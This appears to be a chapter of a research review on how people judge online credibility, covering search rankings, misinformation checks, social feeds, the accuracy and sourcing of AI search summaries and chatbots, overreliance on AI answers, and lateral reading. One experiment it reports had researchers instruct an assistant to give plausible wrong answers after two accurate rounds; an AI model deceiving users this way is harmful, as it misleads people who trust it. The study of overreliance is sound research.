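Many people start with how a site looks. Fogg and colleagues (2002), in *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, had 2,684 people compare two live websites on the same topic, such as health or news, and comment on how credible each one was. The site's "design look" came up most often, in 46.1 percent of the comments, followed by how the site organised its information and what it focused on.

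The comments show what people noticed and thought worth writing down, which may not be what changed their minds. Expertise also seems to change what people look for. Human Factors International, a design consultancy, reports that specialists in a site's subject most often mentioned the site's name and the source of its information, while design ranked only sixth. It also describes a University of Heidelberg study in which focus group members confidently said they would judge a health site by its source, but none of them opened an "About Us" page when they searched.

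The communication researchers Miriam Metzger and Andrew Flanagin describe several heuristics people use online. With the reputation heuristic, people believe a source whose name they know. With endorsement, they believe what other people seem to recommend, and with consistency, they believe what they find on more than one site. These are quick substitutes for the track records, ratings and agreement that Goldman describes. Consistency is the easiest to fake, since one author can publish the same claim on ten sites.

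People also judge a result by its position, which takes even less effort. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tracked college students' eyes as they searched. Some students saw Google's results in the usual order, some saw the top two swapped, and others saw the whole page of ten in reverse. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when their summaries were less relevant to the task. When the order was worse, students examined the results more closely but still did less well.

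Following the ranking is sensible if the best results are usually at the top. But these students looked at evidence against the ranking and still gave the ranking too much weight.

In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) moved the result people needed to different positions on the first page. When it was lower down, people searched for longer and were less likely to find it, especially if they were looking for information rather than a particular website. So people can miss a page they would have recognised as the right one because it is ranked too low.

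People's clicks can also mislead the search engine. Joachims, Granka and colleagues compared clicks with human ratings of relevance and found the clicks "informative but biased" (*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, 2017, a reprint of work from 2005). Suppose two pages are equally good, but the higher one gets twice as many clicks because of its position. A search engine that ranks pages by clicks will keep it on top. Joachims and colleagues found it more useful to compare the results people clicked with the ones they skipped than to count clicks. If someone skips the first result and clicks the third, the third probably looked better to them.

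A later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, states its main finding in its title. It also notes that users can judge a search engine only by the results they see. If the best page on lisinopril is missing from the list, the woman can't tell that from the screen. A featured snippet, a passage that Google copies from one page into a box above the links, may make this worse because it has the advantage of the top position and gives people less reason to read on.

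### Searching to check a story

Schools, governments and social media companies often advise people to search online when they doubt a story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). Each day they picked the most popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality American news sites. Participants and a panel of professional fact-checkers judged most of these articles within two or three days of publication. The researchers used the fact-checkers' most common verdict to classify each article as either true or "false or misleading".

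In the first and fifth experiments, one group searched before judging an article and another did not. In the other three, the same people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The third experiment reused the articles from the second several months later, when more fact-checks might have appeared, and the fourth used only articles about COVID-19. In the fifth, participants had to use Google with a browser extension that recorded their search results.

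Searching made people more likely to rate a false article as true in all five. In the first experiment, the share who did so rose from about 30 percent to 36. But belief in true articles tended to rise as well. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and the last column subtracts the change for false articles from the change for true ones:

| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Change in discernment |
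|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. The same articles, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, Google only | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

The changes for true articles in the second and fourth experiments could be due to chance, and the figures in the last column are less precise than the ones they were calculated from. In the two experiments with separate groups, searching mainly made people more inclined to believe whatever they were checking. The experiments don't show that searching consistently makes people worse at telling true from false.

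The scoring may explain part of this. Aslett and colleagues let people answer "could not determine", and counted that answer together with "false or misleading". Someone who went from unsure to "true" therefore raised the score, but someone who went from unsure to "false" did not lower it. If searching simply helps people make up their minds, belief will seem to rise for every kind of article. A seven-point scale of belief avoids this problem, and on that scale neither experiment with separate groups found a clear effect on false articles. (A four-point scale in the fifth did find a small one.)

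The before-and-after experiments found a rise of about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. They had no group that judged an article twice without searching, so reading the story again may have contributed. But indecision can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment 17.6 percent of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called one true changed to "false".

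Aslett and colleagues suggest that searchers fall into "data voids", topics on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. In the fifth experiment, 38 percent of people who searched about a false article got at least one unreliable news site in their top ten results, compared with 15 percent of those who searched about a true one. People whose results included a fair number of unreliable sites believed false articles more than people who had not searched, but those who got only very reliable sites did not.

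The words people typed made a large difference to whether a search returned an unreliable site. About 9 percent of searches used the article's headline or web address, and 77 percent of those returned an unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". None of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" brought up an unreliable site, but 63 percent of those with both words did, because reliable journalists don't use the phrase.

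This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't prove it because people weren't randomly assigned good or bad results. Those who pasted in headlines also scored lower on digital literacy, so they might have believed the articles anyway. Far more people dropped out of the group that had to search (62 percent) than the group that did not (20 percent), though the remaining participants in the two groups were similar.

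The fact-checkers often disagreed about these articles, and searching raised belief most for the articles they disagreed about most. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles whose verdict did not depend on a single fact-checker, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. So the result applies best to recent and disputable stories. Searching may well work better for a well-known hoax.

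Other evidence suggests that searching can reduce belief in misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet. Their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Searching may have helped because they apparently already doubted the videos and many reliable pages about the pandemic were available. Neither result is strong evidence about courses in lateral reading, which teach people how to check a source instead of just telling them to search.

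### Finding what one already believes

A search on a well-covered topic can also return one-sided results. The woman might type "ibuprofen back pain relief" or "ibuprofen kidney damage", and each search would bring up pages that match. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, argue that people choose search words that fit what they already believe, and that search engines return the most relevant pages for those words. They tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 people.

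In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine, and wrote down what they would type into Google. Between 9 and 34 percent of the search terms were slanted toward one side, depending on the topic. The slant correlated only weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was 0.34 among people who chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 percent of that group said they had searched to confirm what they believed, so most of the slant seems to be unintentional.

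Leung and Urminsky then assigned search terms at random, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs after the search leaned towards the term they had used. The gap between people given opposite terms was smallest for crime rates, at 0.29 standard deviations, and largest for nuclear energy, at 1.39. It disappeared when everyone saw the same results, so the results had caused it, not the wording of the search. In a laboratory, 52 percent of Dutch students who had searched for caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated energy drink, compared with 36 percent of those who had searched for its risks.

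These experiments show what a slanted search can do, but most people's own searches weren't slanted, so another study gives a better idea of the everyday effect. People rated their beliefs about caffeine, wrote a search term, and then searched with either their own term or "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of belief before the search was associated with an extra 0.64 of a point afterwards among people who used their own terms, and 0.55 among those who used the balanced term. The balanced term weakened the link between earlier and later beliefs, but not by much. The slant of people's own terms accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64, or 7 percent.

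People did not correct the slant on their own. In a small study, a second search did not weaken the link between people's old and new beliefs. Asking people beforehand to consider what the opposite search might have turned up cut the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks from 1.67 points to 0.87.

Changing the search results worked better. Leung and Urminsky built their own search engine, which gave some people broader results than they had asked for without telling them. In one test, it alternated the top results for a person's own search about caffeine with the top results for a balanced search, and the average belief about caffeine became half a point more favourable. A chatbot told to give a balanced answer also shifted beliefs. People found the broader results just as useful and relevant as the narrow ones.

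The studies measured whether people's beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate, and there is no agreed answer on whether caffeine is good for people. Balanced results are less clearly helpful when a question has an answer. If the woman searches for ibuprofen and kidney damage, five added pages on how well ibuprofen relieves pain could distract her from the warning she needs. Leung and Urminsky accept that broader results may not help with a specific factual question, and could expose some people to more misinformation where it is common.

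### What a feed leaves out

People who search know what they typed and can try different words, but a social media feed shows them items they didn't search for. Suppose a video called "Ibuprofen wrecked my kidneys" appears in a woman's feed. The platform may have picked it because a friend watched it, because she lingered over a video about back pain, or because it holds most people's attention. None of these is evidence that the video is accurate, and she can't tell which one applied.

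She also can't see which posts the platform didn't show her, whereas in a search she could scroll down to the ninth result. If a hospital posted a calmer explanation that few people watched to the end, it may never reach her. If she sees five frightening videos about ibuprofen in a week, she may conclude that kidney damage is common, when the platform showed her those videos only because she watches others like them.

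The feed does show her how many people have liked and shared a post, and those numbers affect what people believe. In *Credibility perceptions and detection accuracy of fake news headlines on social media* (2022), Luo, Hancock and Markowitz asked people to judge real and fake headlines, some of which carried a large number of Facebook likes. People found both real and fake headlines more credible when they had many likes, so they judged the real ones more accurately and the fake ones less accurately. Searching similarly raised belief in both real and fake articles.

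Likes also attract more likes. In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported an experiment on a news-sharing website in which they gave some comments a single positive vote as soon as they appeared. They chose the comments at random, so quality would not explain any difference in ratings. The next person to see one of these comments was 32 percent more likely to vote for it, and its final rating was 25 percent higher on average.

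Under Goldman's formula, 40,000 likes may be weak evidence that a post is true. People who like a post because it is already popular resemble the writers who copied X. Their likes add evidence only if they would not have liked a false post. Many people may not have considered whether the post was true, and may have liked it because it was funny or came from a friend.

### Too gullible or too doubtful?

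People do fairly well when researchers simply ask them what is true, even though they judge sites by their design, follow the ranking of search results, and can come away from a search believing a false story they had doubted.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 works in which 194,438 participants in 40 countries rated the accuracy of real news items, some true and some that fact-checkers had found false. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was about 0.60 for true items and 0.36 for false ones, a difference of 0.24. In the main analysis, the difference was 1.12 standard deviations, which is large. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen true item would be rated higher than a randomly chosen false one about 79 percent of the time.

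People made slightly larger errors about true news than about false news. On a scale where a perfect judge would rate every true item 1 and every false item 0, the average error was 0.40 for true items and 0.36 for false ones. The bias towards doubt was 0.32 standard deviations, much smaller than people's ability to tell true news from false. People were more doubtful of stories that suited the other political side, whether true or false, but they were no worse at telling which were true.

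Pfänder and Altay argue that getting people to accept true news may do more good than making them more suspicious, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose someone reads 95 true items and five false ones, and accepts 60 percent of the true items and 36 percent of the false ones. They wrongly reject 38 items and wrongly accept about two. Halving their doubts about true items would prevent 19 errors, compared with about one from halving their belief in false items. The errors may not be equally harmful, though, since one false claim about a medicine can do more harm than 38 needless doubts about politics.

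The finding that people lean towards doubt depends on which false items the researchers chose. Most took them from fact-checking websites, whose staff may tend to pick claims that somebody already found suspicious. Three of the 67 works, including the one by Aslett and colleagues, instead collected articles as news sites published them. In those three, people were worse at telling true from false and tended to believe too much. All three were American, which limits how far their results generalize, but new, unchecked articles are closer to what people see online.

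Headline tests also prompt people to think about accuracy, which they may not do while scrolling. Pfänder and Altay acknowledge this, but note that people outside the laboratory may protect themselves by sticking to sources they trust. Headline tests can't measure this because they show everyone the same items.

Searching differs from a headline test in two more important ways. First, searchers' own words help determine which pages they see, whereas people taking the test judge the items they are given. If someone pastes in a false headline, several of the results may repeat it, and a cue such as consistency between pages will then mislead even a person who does well on headlines. Second, a searcher usually wants an answer rather than a verdict on a single claim. The woman has to choose between two serious-looking pages about ibuprofen, one of which doesn't mention her tablet, and practice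 at spotting outlandish news won't help her much in noticing the omission.

Her topic probably protects her more than her skill does. Hospitals and health services have written so much about these two drugs that the first few results are likely to be sound, and she would reach much the same answer whether she followed the ranking, the best-known name or the majority. If she searched for a new supplement by the brand name she had seen in her feed, most of the results might come from people who sell it. Their pages would agree with one another and might well look professional, so following any of those three cues would lead her to the sellers.

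## How often machine answers are wrong and whether people notice

In August 2026, 77 percent of American adults told Pew Research Center that they came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) also reports that 59 percent saw them often or extremely often, up from 45 percent in 2025. Summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them.

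For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. AI Overviews, Google's machine-written summaries, appeared for 13.7 percent of all the searches, 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions, and 34 of the 35 that began with "can". Someone who types "can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril" will very probably see a machine answer before a link.

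People who read a machine answer may never reach the links. In a randomised field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent without making people any more satisfied. Chatbot users don't seem much more willing to click. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they follow the links.

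Fewer people turn to chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey put the share at 10 percent, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) gives a higher figure for Britain, from a survey by the regulator Ofcom that asked about AI in general.

### Correct answers that the sources don't support

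Many machine answers are correct but not fully supported by the sources they cite. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, audited Overviews for the *New York Times* using SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers. In early 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 model generated the Overviews, about 91 percent were correct. Only 39 percent were both correct and fully supported by the passages they cited.

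Roughly 52 percent of Overviews answered the question correctly but included something that their citations didn't support. Oumi's test of support was harder to pass than its test of accuracy, because an Overview counted as accurate if it got the question right, whatever else it contained, but failed on support if it included even one unsupported aside.

Google's AI Overviews became more accurate when Google replaced Gemini 2 with a newer model, but users could less often confirm a correct answer by following its links. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) puts the accuracy of Gemini 2 at 85 percent. With the newer model, the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37 percent to 56 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

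According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three points of their usual result on Google's corrected version, so the errors probably matter little. Google's other objection, that people don't normally search for the kinds of things in SimpleQA, is harder to answer, because SimpleQA's makers chose difficult questions and accuracy on everyday ones could well be higher.

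The figure of one in nine unsupported claims, which news outlets have repeated, comes from Xu and colleagues. They split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and had an AI model compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages:

| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% |
| Support in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Conflicting statements | 1.4% |
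| A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0 percent, but this isn't an error rate, because an unsupported claim can still be true. One Overview stated that a ticket site called AXS was selling tickets for the Coachella festival. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, so the claim counts as unsupported, but it may have been true. Another unsupported claim, that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, looks like a mistake, because a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

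The true figure could be lower than 11 percent. Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from social media sites, which some Overviews cite. If those sites supported every doubtful claim they could have, the figure would fall to about 5.3 percent. Some weather forecasts also changed before the researchers could save the cited page. However, the model's judgements seem sound, since human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 they checked.

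Health had the highest share of supported claims of any topic, at 94.8 percent, but only 74 of the Overviews were about health, and half of the searches were about sport.

Oumi found support for 67 percent of claims, and Xu and colleagues found support for 89 percent. Part of the gap is because Oumi looked only at the passage each link pointed to, while Xu and colleagues looked at the whole page. If an Overview warned about kidneys but linked to a sentence on back pain six paragraphs above the kidney warning, Oumi would count the warning as unsupported and Xu and colleagues would count it as supported. Oumi's measure is probably closer to what a person in a hurry would find after clicking. The two teams also used different questions, so the percentages can't show a trend.

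Better sources do not solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources was largely unrelated to how well the claims were supported. The sites that Overviews cited were more credible on average than the full first page of results, but slightly less credible than the top three links. Someone who used to read only the top few results therefore does not get better sources by reading the Overview instead.

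### Chatbots and the news

Newer models have replaced the ones tested in the early chatbot audits. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists graded the answers ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to 100 news questions. They found significant problems in 51 percent of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded the same four assistants and found significant problems in 45 percent of the answers.

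*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives figures of 31 percent for serious sourcing problems and 20 percent for major inaccuracies. Despite the title, not every significant problem was an error. Gemini did worst, with problems in 76 percent of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. The assistants were already improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent to 37 percent between the two audits. The graders worked for broadcasters, which compete with these assistants for an audience.

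Later chatbots did much better on a narrower test. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit that tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day reports by six BBC regional services. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right and Grok 4 got 95.0. The six chatbots averaged between 89 and 91 percent for five of the services, but only 79.3 percent for Hindi. Accuracy fell by 16 or 17 percentage points when the chatbots had no answer options to choose from, which is how people normally ask questions.

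Most of the errors came from finding the wrong material. In 39 percent of the wrong answers, the chatbot failed to find anything relevant enough, and in another 33 percent it used a source about something similar. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7 percent, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12 percent, and answered 10. A user who opened that link would have found support for an answer that the audit counted as wrong.

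A small mistake in the question lowered accuracy far more. The researchers added one false detail to some of the questions about the United States and Canada. The leading models had scored between 88 and 96 percent on ordinary questions, but on these GPT-5 scored 19 percent and Grok 4 scored 70. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false details but answered only 55 percent of the questions correctly, so spotting the mistake didn't guarantee a right answer. People who half remember a story often ask questions like these. All of these models have newer successors, which may do better.

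NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (July 2026) is a more recent test of false premises. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread. Half of the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six popular chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time.

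NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge a false story at all. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while AI summaries failed more often. Google's summaries corrected most of the stories, but Bing's did not. The comparison favored search engines, because a page of results passed if even one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood, and a searcher might not have clicked that link. Google complained that such questions are rare and that some of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

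An answer can also be right for another place or time but wrong for the person asking. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of them in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were reliable, but several chatbots gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some presented outdated information as current.

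### Questions whose answer is no

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs to nine systems between January and March 2026. Health was the most common topic. Three of the systems were search engines (Baidu, Bing's Chinese version and Sogou), three were the same companies' AI summaries, and three were language models without web access (Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-R1). For the search engines, Liu and colleagues simulated a lazy user who accepts the first result that gives a clear yes or no.

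When the systems gave a definite answer, they were right between 73.2 and 78.9 percent of the time. A system that always answered yes would have done almost as well, because yes was the correct answer to 69 percent of the questions. When the correct answer was no, the search engines were right only 32 to 45 percent of the time, and each language model was right less than 65 percent of the time.

The systems differed more in how often they produced a definite answer. The search engines led to one for more than 83 percent of questions and the AI summaries for roughly 80 percent, but Qwen-Max gave one for only 43 percent. Its definite answers were the most accurate of the nine systems, so giving fewer of them may have had some value, but a user would have had no definite answer to most questions.

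Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the key from passages in an older collection, humans spot-checked it, and some of the facts could have changed since. But mistakes in the key would have to fall very unevenly between yes and no to explain so wide a gap.

The woman's question, whether she can take ibuprofen with lisinopril, is the harder kind. The safe answer is no, or at least not without asking a pharmacist, but many pages recommend ibuprofen for back pain without mentioning lisinopril.

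### An assistant that turned unreliable

An error does little harm if the reader catches it. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, tested whether people catch errors. They gave 917 people in the United States and Britain nine questions each about videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. One question was what the Louvre thieves had dropped. The answer to each question was in one of three videos on the screen.

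One group had only the videos. A second could also question an assistant that was built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and had access to the same videos. The third had what seemed to be the same assistant, but in the last of the three rounds the researchers instructed it to give plausible wrong answers, and it did so more than 90 percent of the time.

The researchers also recorded whether people had watched the part of the video that held the answer. For the longer videos, which ran from one to five minutes, the reported scores and differences give roughly these rates of correct answers:

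| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceiving assistant | 81% | 17% |

Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, the helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 points for short videos and 35 for long ones, while the deceiving assistant lowered it by 29 and 32 points. People's confidence still averaged about 4.5 out of 5 with or without an assistant, and it stayed high even among those who skipped the video and repeated the assistant's false answers.

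Some people did become suspicious. With short videos, the share of people who asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video was 7.9 percent when the assistant was helpful and 15.7 percent when it was deceiving. With long videos, the share rose from 9.9 to 13.8 percent. In the deceiving round, the assistant also no longer saved people time on short videos, probably because some went back to check.

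The assistant had given accurate answers for two rounds before it started giving wrong ones, so anyone who had checked the earlier answers had good reason to trust the next one. By the third round, the share of people who went straight to the assistant without watching the video had already risen by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern a source that becomes unreliable after earning trust. People might have been much warier of an assistant that was wrong from the start.

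Machine answers in daily use are more often a mixture of many right answers and a few wrong ones. The table gives a rough idea of what happens then. Suppose an assistant is right 91 percent of the time, like the Overviews in Oumi's audit, and someone always asks it instead of watching. That person's accuracy would be about

(0.91 × 85) + (0.09 × 17) ≈ 79 percent.

This is much better than the 50 percent people managed with neither the assistant nor the relevant part of the video, but somewhat worse than the 86 percent they managed by watching it. An imperfect assistant therefore improves the answers of people who would otherwise have guessed, but makes people less accurate if they would otherwise have watched the video. The estimate is rough because people chose whether to watch, and those who skipped the video when they had no assistant may have been the least careful.

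### Why people accept wrong answers

According to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people accept wrong answers because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. In the video experiment there may have been few signs to overlook, since a plausible wrong answer looks just like a right one to someone who hasn't watched the video.

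In 2025, Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues had people research cars using either an AI-based search tool or a traditional search engine. Møller and colleagues report that the people with the AI tool finished faster and were about as accurate as the others when the tool was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) add in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that these people found the AI tool more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate.

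Citations can make people trust an answer more without making it any better. In a 2025 experiment with a representative sample of Americans, Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral found that people trusted AI answers less than traditional search, but that adding links increased their trust even when the links were wrong or made up. Møller and colleagues' summary of the experiment describes an effect on trust, which doesn't always lead to reliance.

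Another reason a link is a weak cue is that every Overview Xu and colleagues collected had at least one citation, so the presence of a citation can't separate the well-supported Overviews from the rest. Under take-the-best, a reader should move past a cue that never discriminates and try the next one. The useful cue is the content of the linked page, which the reader has to open and read.

A chatbot's tone also matters. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong for half of the questions. The chatbot had a warm style for some people and a neutral style for others. Everyone was free to look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded where they went.

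When the chatbots were wrong, people agreed with the warm one more often than with the neutral one. But whether people checked an answer depended mostly on the person and hardly on the answer. Some checked everything and others checked nothing, largely depending on how much they had trusted chatbots beforehand. People who consulted a second AI system were more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search were not. This doesn't prove that a second chatbot is the better check, because people chose their own sources, and those who chose another chatbot may have been more skilled at using chatbots.

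The experiment gave people little reason to check. Yazan and colleagues paid £0.10 for each question answered, apparently whether or not the answer was right, so someone who simply accepted the chatbot's answer was behaving much as rational inattention predicts. The woman has more at stake and might check more carefully. But Yazan and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people answering medical questions with an AI system checked other sources less. Those who did search the web became more accurate, but people with the AI system still did worse overall than people without it.

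Many machine answers now come from organisations' own advisers, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's assistant. Customers may reasonably take these answers as the organisation's own, and they are usually trying to finish a task rather than looking for mistakes, so they could be less watchful. But when Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the research on wrong answers from such advisers, they found very few direct tests. Most of the evidence comes from general chatbots and simulated advice, and nobody has yet shown that an organisation's name makes people check less than they would with an ordinary search.

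Blanchard and colleagues also point out that nearly all of the experiments record whether people act on a wrong answer, but few record whether they doubted it. People can doubt an answer and still act on it. The woman might doubt the machine answer, open a cited page, miss the kidney warning and take the ibuprofen anyway. When people follow bad advice, it is therefore often unclear whether they suspected nothing, didn't bother to check, or checked badly.

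People can reach wrong answers even when they use a model that is accurate on the subject. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used leading language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. The models did well when tested alone, but people using them did worse than the models, and no better than people using their usual sources. An audit based on clearly worded questions may therefore overstate how accurate the woman's result will be. If she doesn't mention lisinopril, for instance, even an excellent model can't warn her about it.

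### What people say back to chatbots

Chat records show how people behave outside the artificial conditions of an experiment. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer in 28.7 percent of these exchanges, and carried on without doing either in the rest.

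In the saved chats, 31.9 percent of answers appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33 percent included a web address that users could check. The true share with web addresses was probably higher, because the saved records left out some of the links users had seen. The chats date from 2023 to October 2025, and newer chatbots may cite more pages.

The records cannot show that people accept more than 70 percent of answers unchecked, because they contain no clicks or browsing history. A user who read three other pages before replying "thanks, now make it shorter" is counted as having accepted the answer. Biswas and Lin also had to leave out any answer that nobody replied to, so if someone reads a chatbot's answer, closes the window and asks a pharmacist, that check is missing from the data.

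Other features of the records could make people look more careful than they are. A user who asks a chatbot whether it is sure is relying on the same system that may have made the error. A user who disputes an answer may also be wrong, and Biswas and Lin didn't judge who was right. Users also chose to share many of the chats publicly, perhaps because they had noticed a mistake by the chatbot.

A rate of 28.7 percent could be far too low or more than enough, depending on which answers people questioned. If 10 percent of the answers were wrong and people questioned all of them, they would catch every error and still question about one in five of the right answers. If they picked answers at random, they would miss more than 70 percent of the errors. The records don't show which case is closer to the truth, but they do show that questioning was concentrated in certain conversations, which fits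 Yazan and colleagues' finding that some people check habitually and others hardly at all.

### Rejecting right answers

Researchers have paid much less attention to underreliance, though it appears in the same experiments. Some participants in Yazan and colleagues' study checked every answer because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Checking everything was sensible there because half of the answers were wrong. With a system that is right nine times out of ten, most checks would only confirm the answer.

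Checking everything would also bring back the overload that a summary is meant to relieve. The typical Overview on a health question cites 11 pages, and the woman doesn't have time to read them all before the pharmacy closes.

Searching the web isn't always better than asking a chatbot. Li and Aral's participants trusted traditional search more than AI, but in NPR's test the chatbots were more likely than search results to challenge a false story. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in teaching people to check sources, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when looking for sources outside his own field. Møller and colleagues mention experiments on political questions in which people learned about as much from a chatbot as from searching the web.

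Rejecting a right answer often does little harm. If the woman ignores a correct machine answer and asks the pharmacist the same question, she loses a few minutes. But suppose a friend has told her never to believe anything an AI system writes, so she scrolls past an accurate warning about her kidneys and follows a forum post that recommends ibuprofen. She then takes the same tablets as someone who believed a wrong machine answer.

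## Can people be taught to check what they read online?

The friend wanted to protect the woman by telling her never to believe an AI system, but the advice gave her no way to tell an accurate warning from a wrong one. A better lesson would help her do that with forum posts and videos as well as AI answers.

The main argument for teaching people to check sources is that they can use the skill on any site, while a warning label helps only where a company chooses to show it. People who check a source themselves also make up their own minds about what they find.

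Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020), in *Citizens Versus the Internet*, call this kind of training *boosting* and contrast it with *nudging*. A nudge changes the setting in which people choose, for example by making the most private option the default, and can work without anyone learning anything. A boost improves people's own abilities. Kozyreva and colleagues favour boosts online partly because companies control the design of websites and have the data and money needed to steer users, so public bodies are badly placed to compete with nudges of their own. They also expect general skills to remain useful as technology changes. The case for boosts assumes that people can learn the skill, will remember it, and will bother to use it.

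### What fact-checkers do differently

The best-known skill for checking online information is lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it before reading it closely. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) described it in *Lateral Reading* after watching 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students judge live websites. The participants thought aloud as they worked and could go anywhere online.

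In one task, historians, fact-checkers and students compared two articles about bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the other from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article had an abstract and a list of references, and seven of the ten historians commented on the references. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, but 60 percent of the students chose the College.

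In another task, they judged an article on minimumwage.com, a site run by a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. In a third, they had to find out who paid the legal costs of nine Californian students who sued the state over job protection for teachers.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
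| Judging minimumwage.com (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Finding who paid for the lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Time taken to find who paid | 128 seconds | 121 seconds | 102 seconds |

The students were the fastest at finding who had paid, but many relied on partisan websites or didn't confirm the name. The fact-checkers took longer because they looked through the search results before clicking, which Wineburg and McGrew called "click restraint".

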